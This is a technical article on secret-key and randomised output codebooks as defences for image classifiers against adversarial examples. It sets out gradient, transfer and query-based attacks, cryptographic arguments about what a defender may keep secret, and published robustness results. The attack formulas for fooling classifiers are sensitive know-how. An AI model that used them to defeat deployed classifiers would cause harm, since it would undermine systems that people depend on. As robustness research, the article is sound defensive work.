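# Secret-key and randomised output encodings as defences against adversarial examples

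## How gradient attacks work and how classes can be encoded

Secret-key and randomised output encodings are defences for neural classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. A classifier with one of these defences instead gives each class a codeword, usually a string of bits, and picks the class whose codeword is closest to the network's output. The defender keeps the table of codewords secret or draws it at random, hoping that an attacker cannot work out how to change an input to force a wrong answer. Whether this works depends on how attackers find such changes.

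### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that the changed image $x'$ be close to the original $x$ and that the network assign it a class other than the true one. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one that the attacker chose beforehand.

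An evaluator must fix in advance a budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three widely used norms: $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. On a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, a common $L_\infty$ budget for small colour photographs is 0.031, or about eight of the 256 brightness levels, and the attacker may change every value in the image by up to that much at once. A claim of robustness is meaningless without a stated budget, since an attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog.

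*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of $n$ input values. The attacker adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative one. Every change increases the sum, so it grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight. For a fixed ε, the effect therefore grows with the number of input values. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, so at ε = 0.031 the sum grows by about 95 times the average absolute weight. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero because its changes cancel on average. The usefulness of an error-correcting code depends on this difference between random and directed errors, as discussed below.

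### Following the gradient

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest.

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction and spends the whole budget on it:

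$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $y$ the true class and $L$ the loss. The method computes one gradient per image, so it is suited to quick checks and to producing adversarial examples in bulk. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 gave a shallow classifier an error rate of 99.9 per cent.

One long step can overshoot, because the gradient at the starting image describes only its immediate neighbourhood. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

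$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, $S$ is the set of changes the budget allows, and $\Pi$ moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point within it. PGD is the usual test of a classifier within a fixed budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. They also trained networks on PGD's own output (adversarial training) and kept 46 per cent accuracy against their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs. Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences they examined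 but still measured 47 per cent accuracy for this one, which makes the 46 per cent figure a useful benchmark for other defences of the period.

The Carlini-Wagner attack asks a different question: what is the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class $t$? In its $L_2$ form it searches for a $w$ that minimises

$$\big\|\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)-x\big\|_2^2 + c\cdot f\big(\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)\big),$$
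$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The tanh expression is the changed image, written so that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. $Z$ stands for the logits, the network's outputs before conversion to probabilities. The first term measures the size of the change. The second is a margin that falls as the target's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attacker looks for the smallest $c$ for which the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of $f$, and the usual cross-entropy loss performed worst. For that loss, they measured an average gradient of about a millionth near the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single $c$ worked throughout the search. Philippon and Gagné (2023) also use this margin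 in PGD, in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*.

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence, so careful evaluators run several and count an input as safe only if all of them fail. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) lists the attacks combined in AutoAttack: two self-tuning versions of PGD; FAB, which looks for the nearest class boundary; and Square, which uses no gradients.

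### What the attacker can get at

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all need a gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences. NIST counts adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they target, as white-box. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only send inputs and read the outputs, which may be labels alone or include confidence scores. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might, for instance, know the architecture but not the weights. For hidden codes, the concern is a grey-box attacker who knows everything except the key, or everything except the key and some of the weights.

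An attacker who lacks the target's weights can still use PGD by training a substitute network, computing adversarial examples on it and sending them to the target. This transfer attack works because different networks often fail on the same changed input, even when their architectures and training data differ. The attacker can train the substitute on similar public data or on labels that the target supplies. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), 2,000 label queries were enough to train substitutes with more than 100,000 parameters. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow needed only 800 queries to make a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19 per cent of their adversarial inputs and one hosted by Google misclassify 88.94 per cent.

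Adversarial examples transfer unevenly between networks, though. Goodfellow and colleagues tested transfer between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6 per cent of the examples computed on the ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9 per cent of those computed on the adversarially trained one.

Transfer is the obvious way round a secret codebook, because the substitute can have ordinary outputs whatever encoding the target uses. Carlini and Wagner argue that anyone proposing a defence must show that it breaks transfer, and they suggest testing this with examples made at a high $\kappa$, which fool the substitute by a wide margin.

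*Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, also describes black-box attacks that need no substitute model and use only the target's outputs. One method estimates each component of the gradient by nudging a single input value up and then down and comparing the two scores. Doing this for all 3,072 values of a small colour image takes 6,144 queries per step, so practical versions use fewer queries.

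### From one output per class to a codebook

The last layer of an ordinary classifier for $M$ classes has $M$ logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\exp(z_i)}$$

In a one-hot encoding, the training target for class $k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and 0 elsewhere. An attacker who wants a cat image classified as a dog therefore knows to raise the dog output or lower the cat output.

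In the 1990s, Dietterich and Bakiri developed an alternative in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, to reduce ordinary errors rather than to defend against attacks. Their method starts from a codebook, a table with one row per class and one column per output. Each row is the codeword of its class. Each column splits the classes into two groups, those with a 1 and those with a 0, and one binary classifier, or one output unit of a shared network, learns to tell the groups apart. At test time, the outputs form a bit string, and the decoder chooses the class whose codeword differs from it in the fewest positions, that is, the one at the smallest Hamming distance.

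The number of wrong bits the decoder can correct depends on $d$, the smallest Hamming distance between any two rows. With at most $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ wrong bits, the output is still closer to the true codeword than to any other, so the decoder corrects them all. Detecting errors is easier than correcting them. It takes at least $d$ wrong bits to turn one codeword into another, so a decoder that accepts only exact codewords detects up to $d-1$. Correcting errors weakens detection. If the decoder accepts any output within $r$ bits of a codeword (with $r$ no larger than the number it can correct) and otherwise returns no class, then $d-r$ wrong bits can produce an accepted wrong answer.

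Any two one-hot codewords differ in exactly two positions, so the code cannot correct any bit errors. Dietterich and Bakiri's 15-bit code for ten digits has a minimum distance of seven, so it can correct up to three.

### Four classes in seven bits

Dietterich and Bakiri's recipe for an exhaustive code uses every possible way of splitting the classes into two groups. Four classes allow seven such splits. With cat, dog, ship and truck as the classes, the codebook is:

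| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Column 5, for example, separates animals from vehicles, and column 1 separates cats from everything else. Any two rows differ in exactly four places, so $d = 4$. The code can correct one wrong bit or, with exact matching, detect up to three.

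Take a picture of a dog, whose codeword is 0000111, and a decoder with a rejection threshold of one bit.

| Output | Wrong bits | Distance to cat | To dog | To ship | To truck | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0100111 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Dog |
| 0101111 | 2, 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | None |
| 0101011 | 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Truck |

With one wrong bit, the decoder still returns "dog". With two, the output is equally far from the codewords for cat, dog and truck, so the threshold rejects it. Without a threshold, Dietterich and Bakiri break ties by choosing the class that comes first, here the cat. With three wrong bits, the decoder returns "truck", and the distances don't reveal the error, because the nearest codeword is one bit away and the next nearest is three, just as with one wrong bit. A threshold of zero would have rejected this output, but also the first one.

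Real networks usually output numbers between 0 and 1 rather than exact bits. Dietterich and Bakiri add up the absolute differences between the outputs and each codeword, choose the class with the smallest total, and measure confidence by the gap between the nearest and second-nearest codewords. A system can reject an input when this gap is small, as well as when the distance to the nearest codeword is large.

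The third output also shows how much the codebook helps an attacker. Dog and truck differ in columns 2, 4, 5 and 7, and flipping any three of these produces "truck". There are 35 ways to choose three bits out of seven, and only four of them produce "truck". An attacker with the codebook can pick one of those four, while an attacker who flips three bits at random hits one about 11 times in 100. This calculation overstates the strength of the defence, because it assumes an attacker who can flip output bits one by one and learns nothing from failures.

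### Whether distance helps against an attacker

In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Verma and Swami applied output codes to adversarial examples. They argue that changing a single logit can change the prediction of a one-hot softmax classifier, whereas a code with a large distance between codewords forces the attacker to change many outputs together. A small change $\delta x$ to the input changes the logits by roughly $J\,\delta x$, where the matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of each logit to each pixel. If $J$ is about equally large under both designs, as they observed on several datasets, a greater distance between classes in output space means that the attacker must make a larger change to the image.

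The comparison with a noisy telephone line is limited because, as Verma and Swami themselves point out, coding theory deals with random noise and an attacker's changes are not random. *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers* (Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues, 2026) proved that when independent Gaussian noise disturbs each binary classifier, a large Hamming distance is both necessary and sufficient to reduce the code's extra errors. When the noise acts on whole classes, so that the columns share it, the extra errors do not vanish for any codebook. Adversarial changes are very different from independent noise, because every column receives the same changed input and the attacker has chosen the change to make the columns fail together. The code is still guaranteed to correct $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ flipped bits, but this guarantee does not limit how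 many bits a single small change to the image can flip.

The attacker does have to adapt to the code. The Carlini-Wagner margin takes for granted that the largest logit marks the predicted class, which is false for codewords. *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018) replaces it with a difference of distances. With $C_i$ for the codeword of class $i$ and $D$ for the distance, the new margin is in essence

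$$f(x') = \max\Big(D\big(z(x'), C_t\big) - \min_{i\neq t} D\big(z(x'), C_i\big),\; 0\Big),$$

which reaches zero when the output is at least as near to the target's codeword as to any other. The repair is easy for anyone who has the codebook. Anyone who lacks it cannot evaluate $f$, let alone follow its gradient, even with every weight of the network in hand. Hidden codes rest on this.

### Three uses of chance

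Picking codewords at random lowers accuracy only slightly. Dietterich and Bakiri note that random strings of length $L$ differ in $L/2$ places on average, which is enough for a decent code. When they randomly reassigned codewords to classes five times in a text-to-speech task, decision trees got between 73.3 and 73.8 per cent of letters right, with no significant difference between the assignments. A defender can therefore choose among a great many codebooks that work about equally well. Papers use this freedom in three ways, and it is not always clear from a paper's title and abstract which one it means.

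A codebook can be generated at random and still be public. Philippon and Gagné drew 16-bit codewords at random, redrew any that differed from an earlier one in fewer than eight places, and then tested the finished classifiers against white-box attackers who had the whole codebook. They used randomness only to find a good code, and the defence did not depend on keeping that code secret.

With a hidden codebook, the defender draws the table once, trains the network to it and never publishes it. The defence depends on the attacker not knowing the table, so the table could serve as a key in the cryptographic sense, the one part of a system that must stay secret when everything else is public (Kerckhoffs's principle). The classifier uses the same table for every answer, so whatever an attacker learns about the table from one query remains true for the next, until the defender retrains.

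If the defender draws a new codebook for each query, there is no fixed codebook to steal. The attacker may know the weights, the method and the distribution from which codebooks are drawn, but not which codebook will be used for the next input. Athalye and colleagues count this as white-box access because only the outcome of the random draw is hidden. Without guessing that outcome, the attacker can look for a change to the image that works on average over many draws.

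## Deciding what the defender may keep secret

Calling a hidden codebook a key compares it to the secret key in a cipher. Cryptographers have strict rules about which secrets a system may depend on, and a codebook meets some of these rules more easily than others.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and security through obscurity

In 1883 the linguist Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves for years. Two concern secrecy. The system, meaning the tables, dictionaries and machines but not the key, must not need to be secret, so that it can fall into enemy hands without doing harm. The correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. The French army of his day used a code dictionary, which replaced words and phrases with numbers or groups of letters. Kerckhoffs rejected it because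 so many people would need access to it that any engagement might reveal it to the enemy.

Cryptographers now call the requirement that a system stay secure even when attackers know how it works Kerckhoffs's principle. The opposite practice, relying on attackers not knowing how a system works, is security through obscurity. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, since the attacker must first find out how it works. They object to making secrecy the main protection, because attackers can still find a hidden flaw and outside researchers who might have reported it cannot examine the system.

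In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine transfer attacks across 181 image classifiers, some with a defence and some without, to measure how much secrecy can help. The attacks worked best when the substitute and target were either both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on undefended substitutes lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by 49.2 percentage points more than attacks built on the best defended substitute. Against defended targets, attacks built on even the worst defended substitute lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more than those built on undefended ones. A defender therefore gains something by hiding whether it has a defence, but an attacker who guesses between the two possibilities has an even chance of being right.

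A cipher with a secret key also depends on something the attacker does not know, but it is not an example of obscurity, because anyone may study the algorithm and look for flaws. According to the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, all the security should reside in the key because systems inevitably fall into enemy hands through mistakes, espionage, capture or reverse engineering. If a key leaks, its owners can replace it and keep the algorithm, but if they relied on a secret method and it leaked, they would have to invent a new one.

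How the defender chose a codebook and what happens when it leaks matter more than its form, even though a codebook is a table and so looks more like the army's dictionary than a key.

### Five tests for a key

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, sets two conditions for a value that a defender keeps secret. The defender must be able to generate a new value efficiently, and an attacker must not be able to extract any information about the secret value by querying the system. Three more conditions follow from the way ciphers use keys: the rest of the method must be public, the set of possible keys must be too large to search, and knowing other keys must not help the attacker.

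If the method is public and only the code is hidden, the attacker knows the architecture, the training data and procedure, the codeword length, the distribution from which the defender draws the codewords, and the decoding rule. A defender who also needs to hide one of these is relying on obscurity. Keeping the rejection threshold secret as well adds little protection, because it is a single small number and an attacker can try every plausible value.

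The set of possible codebooks is easily large enough if the defender draws the bits at random. In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) proposed a classifier with a hidden random codebook and pointed out that the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of classes. But if the defender takes a published code and hides only which class has which row, the attacker has very little to guess. For example, there are only 24 ways to assign the four codewords in the table above to four classes. An attacker can also reproduce a random codebook if the defender generated it from a fixed, published seed, as researchers often do so that others can reproduce their results.

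Drawing a new table takes no time, but the network has learned to output the old codewords, so the defender has to retrain it and deploy the new weights. Shi and colleagues see no danger of security through obscurity in their design, because almost any draw gives an accurate classifier and the owner can always sample fresh bits. Their argument leaves out the retraining that each new draw requires. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys essential but deceptive, since an army could not count on using it during a long campaign. The defender must also guard the trained weights as closely as the table, because anyone who can run the network on a few labelled images can see roughly which codeword it outputs for each class.

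Because the method is public, an attacker can draw codebooks and train networks just as the defender does. This practice may be very useful, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, and an image that fools several of the attacker's networks may well fool the defender's. It would not help against a good cipher, where a message encrypted under one key reveals nothing about a message encrypted under another. Transfer also limits the benefit of replacing the codebook, since an attacker's old adversarial examples may still work after the change.

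Some secrets are bad choices because they leak in normal use. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a fixed random vector that the defender adds to the network's output. An attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A codebook leaks just as easily if a service returns the network's raw outputs, because a clear picture of a cat then produces an output close to the cat's codeword. If the service returns only class labels, the codebook leaks more slowly. It can still leak because it helps determine the boundaries between classes, so the labels of images near those boundaries carry information about it.

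### What an evaluation may treat as hidden

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) make the case for building a secret into a classifier in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*. They argue that the attacker usually knows as much as the defender, or can easily learn it, and so gets round each new defence. They also argue from cryptographic practice that no algorithm is secure without a secret. They conclude that the defender needs an information advantage, and that defences against white-box attackers will rarely be used in practice. Their defence puts a keyed block in front of an ordinary classifier. In their tests, this block shuffles the pixels in a secret order. They cite Kerckhoffs to justify publishing everything but the key.

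Security does not always need a secret. The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 contains none, yet nobody has published a way to find two inputs that give the same output. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified almost half of its test images correctly against attackers who knew everything about it. A defender may still use a secret, however, and a classifier on a protected server has one available.

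Taran and colleagues also have to hide more than the key. They concede that an attacker who could see the keyed block's output would easily discover the key, or could train a stand-in for the block and attack through that. They therefore assume that attackers cannot access the system's internal values or parameters. This assumption alone does not make the defence rely on obscurity, since a cipher's internal values are also secret while it runs. But it gives the defender much more to protect. For a hidden code, the defender has to protect a file of perhaps millions of weights, with a copy on every machine that runs the classifier.

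They also require each installation to have its own key, and the key to have at least as much entropy (randomness, measured in bits) as the input, to rule out a brute-force search. The entropy requirement is stricter than it needs to be for this purpose, because 128 random bits already put a search beyond any existing computer. Shannon's theory sets a similar condition, but for a cipher that no amount of computing can break. A codebook for ten classes usually has far less entropy than a photograph, and this is not a serious weakness.

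Athalye and colleagues instead set a minimum that any compelling threat model (a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities) should grant the attacker. This minimum does not include the weights, so a defender may keep a codebook hidden. But the defender may not rely on limits to the attacker's computing power. If an attack takes ten seconds against one defence and one second against another, they do not count the slower attack as a gain in robustness. A defender therefore cannot dismiss an attack on a hidden code just because it involves training a few dozen networks.

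Carlini and colleagues are stricter. They assume the attacker knows the defence's inner workings completely, and they do not accept a secret algorithm even against a black-box attacker. They do allow a small secret that meets their two conditions. Randomness drawn at each query qualifies if the attacker knows its distribution. It is less clear whether a hidden codebook qualifies. It is fixed, like the random vector in their counterexample, though not always as easy to read. The weights also reveal the codebook, so an evaluator cannot keep it secret in a white-box test, which requires giving the attacker the weights.

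| Position | The attacker has | The defender may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Taran and colleagues | Architecture, training and test data, the label for any chosen input | The key, internal values and parameters |
| Shi and colleagues | The training algorithm and data, the construction, labels for a number of queries | The random choices made when building the classifier, intermediate outputs |
| Athalye and colleagues | At least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access | Possibly the weights, the training data and the outcome of random draws |
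| Carlini and colleagues | Full knowledge of the system | A small secret that is easy to replace and impossible to extract |

These differences affect what counts as breaking a defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks on thirteen defences, including Verma and Swami's error-correcting codes. All thirteen had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, so the attackers could use the architecture, the weights and any other information they needed. An attack of this kind on a public code shows how much protection remains once the codebook has leaked. It does not refute a claim about a hidden code, and Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack must stay within the defence's stated threat model.

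### Fooling a classifier without its key

To read an encrypted message, an eavesdropper needs the right key, and a key that is wrong in one bit normally produces gibberish. To fool a classifier, an attacker needs only an input that works under most keys. Let $F_k$ be the classifier that the defender gets by training with key $k$, let $y$ be the true class of an image $x$, and let $S$ be the set of changes that the budget allows. The attacker looks for

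$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \Pr_k\big[F_k(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\text{no class}\}\big].$$

The defender's actual key appears nowhere in this expression. The attacker can draw keys $k_1,\dots,k_n$, train a network with each, and follow the average of their gradients:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(F_{k_i}(x+\delta),y\big).$$

The number of possible keys hardly affects how many the attacker needs to test, just as a poll of a large country needs no bigger a sample than a poll of a small one. Suppose the attacker chooses a change to the input and then tests it on $n$ networks with newly drawn keys. The share of networks it fools estimates its success rate over all keys, with a standard error of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 100 networks, the standard error is at most five percentage points, whether there are a thousand possible keys or $2^{100}$. Carlini and colleagues warn that an exponentially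 large space of random choices may not make attacks exponentially harder.

Athalye and colleagues demonstrated the point on a defence that resized each image at random and padded it with zeros before classifying it, with more than 12,000 possible combinations of size and padding. The defence's designers had tested it against an attack that used a small, fixed set of these combinations, and it kept 32.8 per cent accuracy. The designers judged an attack over many more combinations to be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimised their attack over the whole distribution by sampling from it at each step, and accuracy fell to zero.

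Sampling hidden codebooks requires a training run for every new key, whereas sampling a random resizing takes almost no computation. But the attacker can train the networks in advance and use them against every image. Unlike two cipher keys, which can turn the same message into unrelated ciphertexts, two codebooks must lead to the same answer on almost every ordinary photograph, or the classifier would be useless. The key can therefore make a difference only on unusual inputs. Shi and colleagues call transfer "a major show-stopper" for models that rely on hidden information, but argue that training on random splits of the classes reduces it. Only measurements of transfer can test that argument, and the size of the key space has little bearing on it.

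### Where a key can stay hidden

A hidden codebook is most likely to work as a defence when the classifier runs on a remote server. Shi and colleagues assume such a server, which returns only a class or a refusal. This assumption is realistic, since Fenaux and colleagues describe the parameters of most real systems as closely guarded secrets and regard query limits as the main defence against black-box attacks. However, an attacker can get around both the secrecy and the query limits by training substitute models on public data and transferring adversarial examples from them.

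The assumption of secrecy fails when the defender publishes the weights, and it is weak when the model ships inside a product. Taran and colleagues list special devices and chips among the places where a key can be safe, and suggest that each self-driving car could have a classifier with its own key. Hardware protection may slow an attacker down, but the owner of a car or phone can work on it for as long as they like. If every device uses the same codebook, an attacker who opens one device learns the codebook for all of them. Separate codebooks limit the damage but require a training run for each device or small batch. Even then, each device an attacker opens gives them another trained network to average over.

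A secret also serves only one of the purposes of a robust classifier, which is to resist attackers. Carlini and colleagues contrast a spam detector, whose attackers may have no direct access to the model, with a self-driving car's vision system, for which an engineer may want to know the worst that could happen. A secret codebook may make it harder for a spammer to find a message that gets through. But it gives no assurance about the worst case, because the harmful inputs still exist and rain or glare may produce one by chance.

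### Stating the claim

Guidance from 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from work on language models, but it also applies here. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concerns instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads. It tested each defence with attacks tailored to it, expressly to avoid security through obscurity. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) follows Kerckhoffs in assuming an attacker who knows the design and has enough computing power, but it does not rule out defences whose practical security relies on computational complexity. A hidden code could qualify as such a defence if its defender can show that getting round the codebook is computationally hard.

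*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) covers defences meant to stop people copying a model by training another on its outputs. It argues that nobody can meaningfully compare defences that lack a stated threat model, and recommends testing each against a range of attackers. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) provides a usable threat model for the grey-box case. Its adaptive attacker knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights or gradients, and can query the defended system for up to ten rounds.

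A testable claim about a hidden code would report robust accuracy at a stated perturbation budget against a grey-box attacker. This attacker knows the architecture, the training data and the distribution of codebooks, and can make a stated number of label queries, but doesn't have the weights or the codebook. The claim would also report robust accuracy against the same attacker given both. Secrecy contributes at most the difference between the two figures, and its contribution may be less if the grey-box attacks were weak.

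Carlini and colleagues also ask defenders to publish their source code and the trained model they tested. A defender who relies on a secret codebook can still do this by publishing one trained network with its codebook, then drawing a new codebook and training another network for use. Outside researchers can then test whether attacks developed on the published network also work on the one in use.

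## Choosing a code and testing it against an attacker who knows it

Before relying on a secret codebook, a defender needs to know how well the classifier resists attack when the codebook is public. Most of the early gains in robustness disappeared when attackers adapted to the code, although classifiers built from fully separate networks kept some. Redundant bits in a code seem to force an attacker to change many outputs at once, which gave some reason in 2019 to expect good resistance even with a public codebook.

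### Verma and Swami's classifier

Verma and Swami took their codewords from a Hadamard matrix, a square array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. (The −1s do the job of 0s.) For CIFAR-10, the matrix with 16 rows supplies ten codewords of 16 bits each. Any two of them differ in eight places, so the decoder can correct three wrong bits. No code of this size has a larger minimum distance, because the Plotkin bound limits the distance $d$ between $M$ codewords of $N$ bits to

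$$d \le \left\lfloor \frac{N}{2}\cdot\frac{M}{M-1} \right\rfloor,$$

which is 8 for ten classes and 16 bits.

Their decoder replaces softmax. It passes each raw output $z_j$ through the tanh function, a sigmoid (S-shaped) function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. It then gives class $k$, with codeword $C_k$, the probability

$$p_k = \frac{\max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_k,\,0)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_i,\,0)}.$$

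This is still nearest-codeword decoding. The squared distance from the squeezed outputs to $C_k$ is $\|\tanh(z)\|^2 + N - 2\tanh(z)\cdot C_k$. Only the last term depends on the class, so the codeword with the largest dot product is the nearest.

Squeezing limits how much any one output can contribute. Suppose a two-class classifier outputs 6 and −6, and an attacker raises the second output to 10 without changing the first. Softmax then gives the wrong class a probability of 98 per cent. A decoder that squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1 and divides by the total gives each class about 50 per cent. To get a confident wrong answer from this decoder, the attacker must also lower the first output. With a 16-bit code, the attacker has to move several outputs in the right directions at once.

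Verma and Swami also noticed that the output bits of a single network tend to be wrong together, which makes the effective distance between codewords smaller than their distance in the codebook. They therefore used four networks that shared no weights, each producing a quarter of the codeword. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Classifier | Networks | Unchanged images | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
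|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, softmax | 1 | 86.4 | 7.0 | 8 |
| 16-bit code | 1 | 86.6 | 9.9 | 8 |
| One-hot, sigmoid decoder | 2 | 87.7 | 10.0 | 24 |
| 16-bit code | 4 | 88.8 | 51.5 | 76 |
| 32-bit code | 4 | 89.1 | 57.4 | 78 |
| 64-bit code | 4 | 89.6 | 60.1 | 76 |
| One-hot, adversarial training | 1 | 87.1 | 47.0 | 8 |

Neither the code nor the separate networks alone did much against PGD, but the two together appeared to beat adversarial training, with about a twentieth as many weights and no loss of accuracy on unchanged images. Verma and Swami added that their classifier usually gave adversarial examples a low probability, so a user could spot them, and that its robustness did not seem to come from hidden gradients. They gave the attacker full access to the model but used standard attacks without adapting them to the new decoder.

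### Making the columns differ

A codebook with distant rows can still have columns that are too similar. The usual way to build a Hadamard matrix is to place four copies of a smaller one in a square and reverse the signs of the last copy. In the 16-row matrix, column 1 therefore matches column 9 in the first eight rows, column 2 matches column 10, and so on. A codebook made from the first ten rows has eight such pairs, and the two classifiers in a pair disagree about only two of the ten classes. The first column has a 1 in every row, so its classifier has nothing to learn unless the designer alters the column. Verma and Swami used the first rows of their matrices and left the correlation between columns to future work.

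Song, Kang and Tay (2019), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, made column diversity part of the design rule. Counting differing positions isn't enough, because two columns with opposite bits define the same task. In a codebook for cat, dog, ship and truck, the columns 1100 and 0011 differ everywhere, yet both separate animals from vehicles, and an image that fools one classifier is likely to fool the other. Song and colleagues instead measure the variation of information between two columns $a$ and $b$:

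$$\mathrm{VI}(a,b) = H(a) + H(b) - 2I(a,b).$$

$H$ is the entropy of a column's split, which is one bit when the split is even, and $I$ is the information that one split gives about the other. For 1100 and 0011 the result is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. For 1100 and 1010 it is two bits, because knowing whether something is an animal does not help predict its side of the second split.

An exact search for the best codebook is impractical, so Song and colleagues use simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer and fewer bad changes as it goes on. It looks for the codebook with the smallest value of

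$$\sum_{i\neq j} \frac{1}{H(r_i,r_j)^2} + \eta \sum_{m\neq n}\frac{1}{\mathrm{VI}(c_m,c_n)^2},$$

where $H(r_i,r_j)$ is the Hamming distance between two rows, $c_m$ and $c_n$ are columns, and η balances the two sums. The pairs that are closest together contribute most, so the search works mainly on them.

Philippon and Gagné use a simpler rule that suits random codebooks. After drawing the rows, they check that every two columns differ in at least three classes, and that they still do when the bits of one column are flipped. If any pair fails, they replace rows one at a time until all the columns pass. They had to relax the rule for longer codes, and at 64 bits they only required each pair to differ in at least one class. Ten classes can be split into two groups in only 511 ways, so it gets harder to keep the columns different as their number grows.

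Good columns don't guarantee that the trained classifiers use different features, so Song and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that rewards less certain outputs. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the system with ten binary classifiers kept 41.2 per cent accuracy with this term and 17.0 per cent without it. Their best system, with 30 classifiers, kept 71.6 per cent at ε = 0.04. They also ran a Carlini-Wagner attack and two others, and adapted PGD in two small ways to suit the code.

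*Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025) learns the codebook from data. It first trains a network, without labels, to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. A penalty discourages any two output columns from resembling each other. The codeword of each class is then the average output over its labelled pictures, and further training pushes each output away from the codewords of other classes. In one version the codebook stays fixed after the first stage, and in another it changes with every batch of training images. A third version takes the finished codebook from the second and trains a network on it from scratch.

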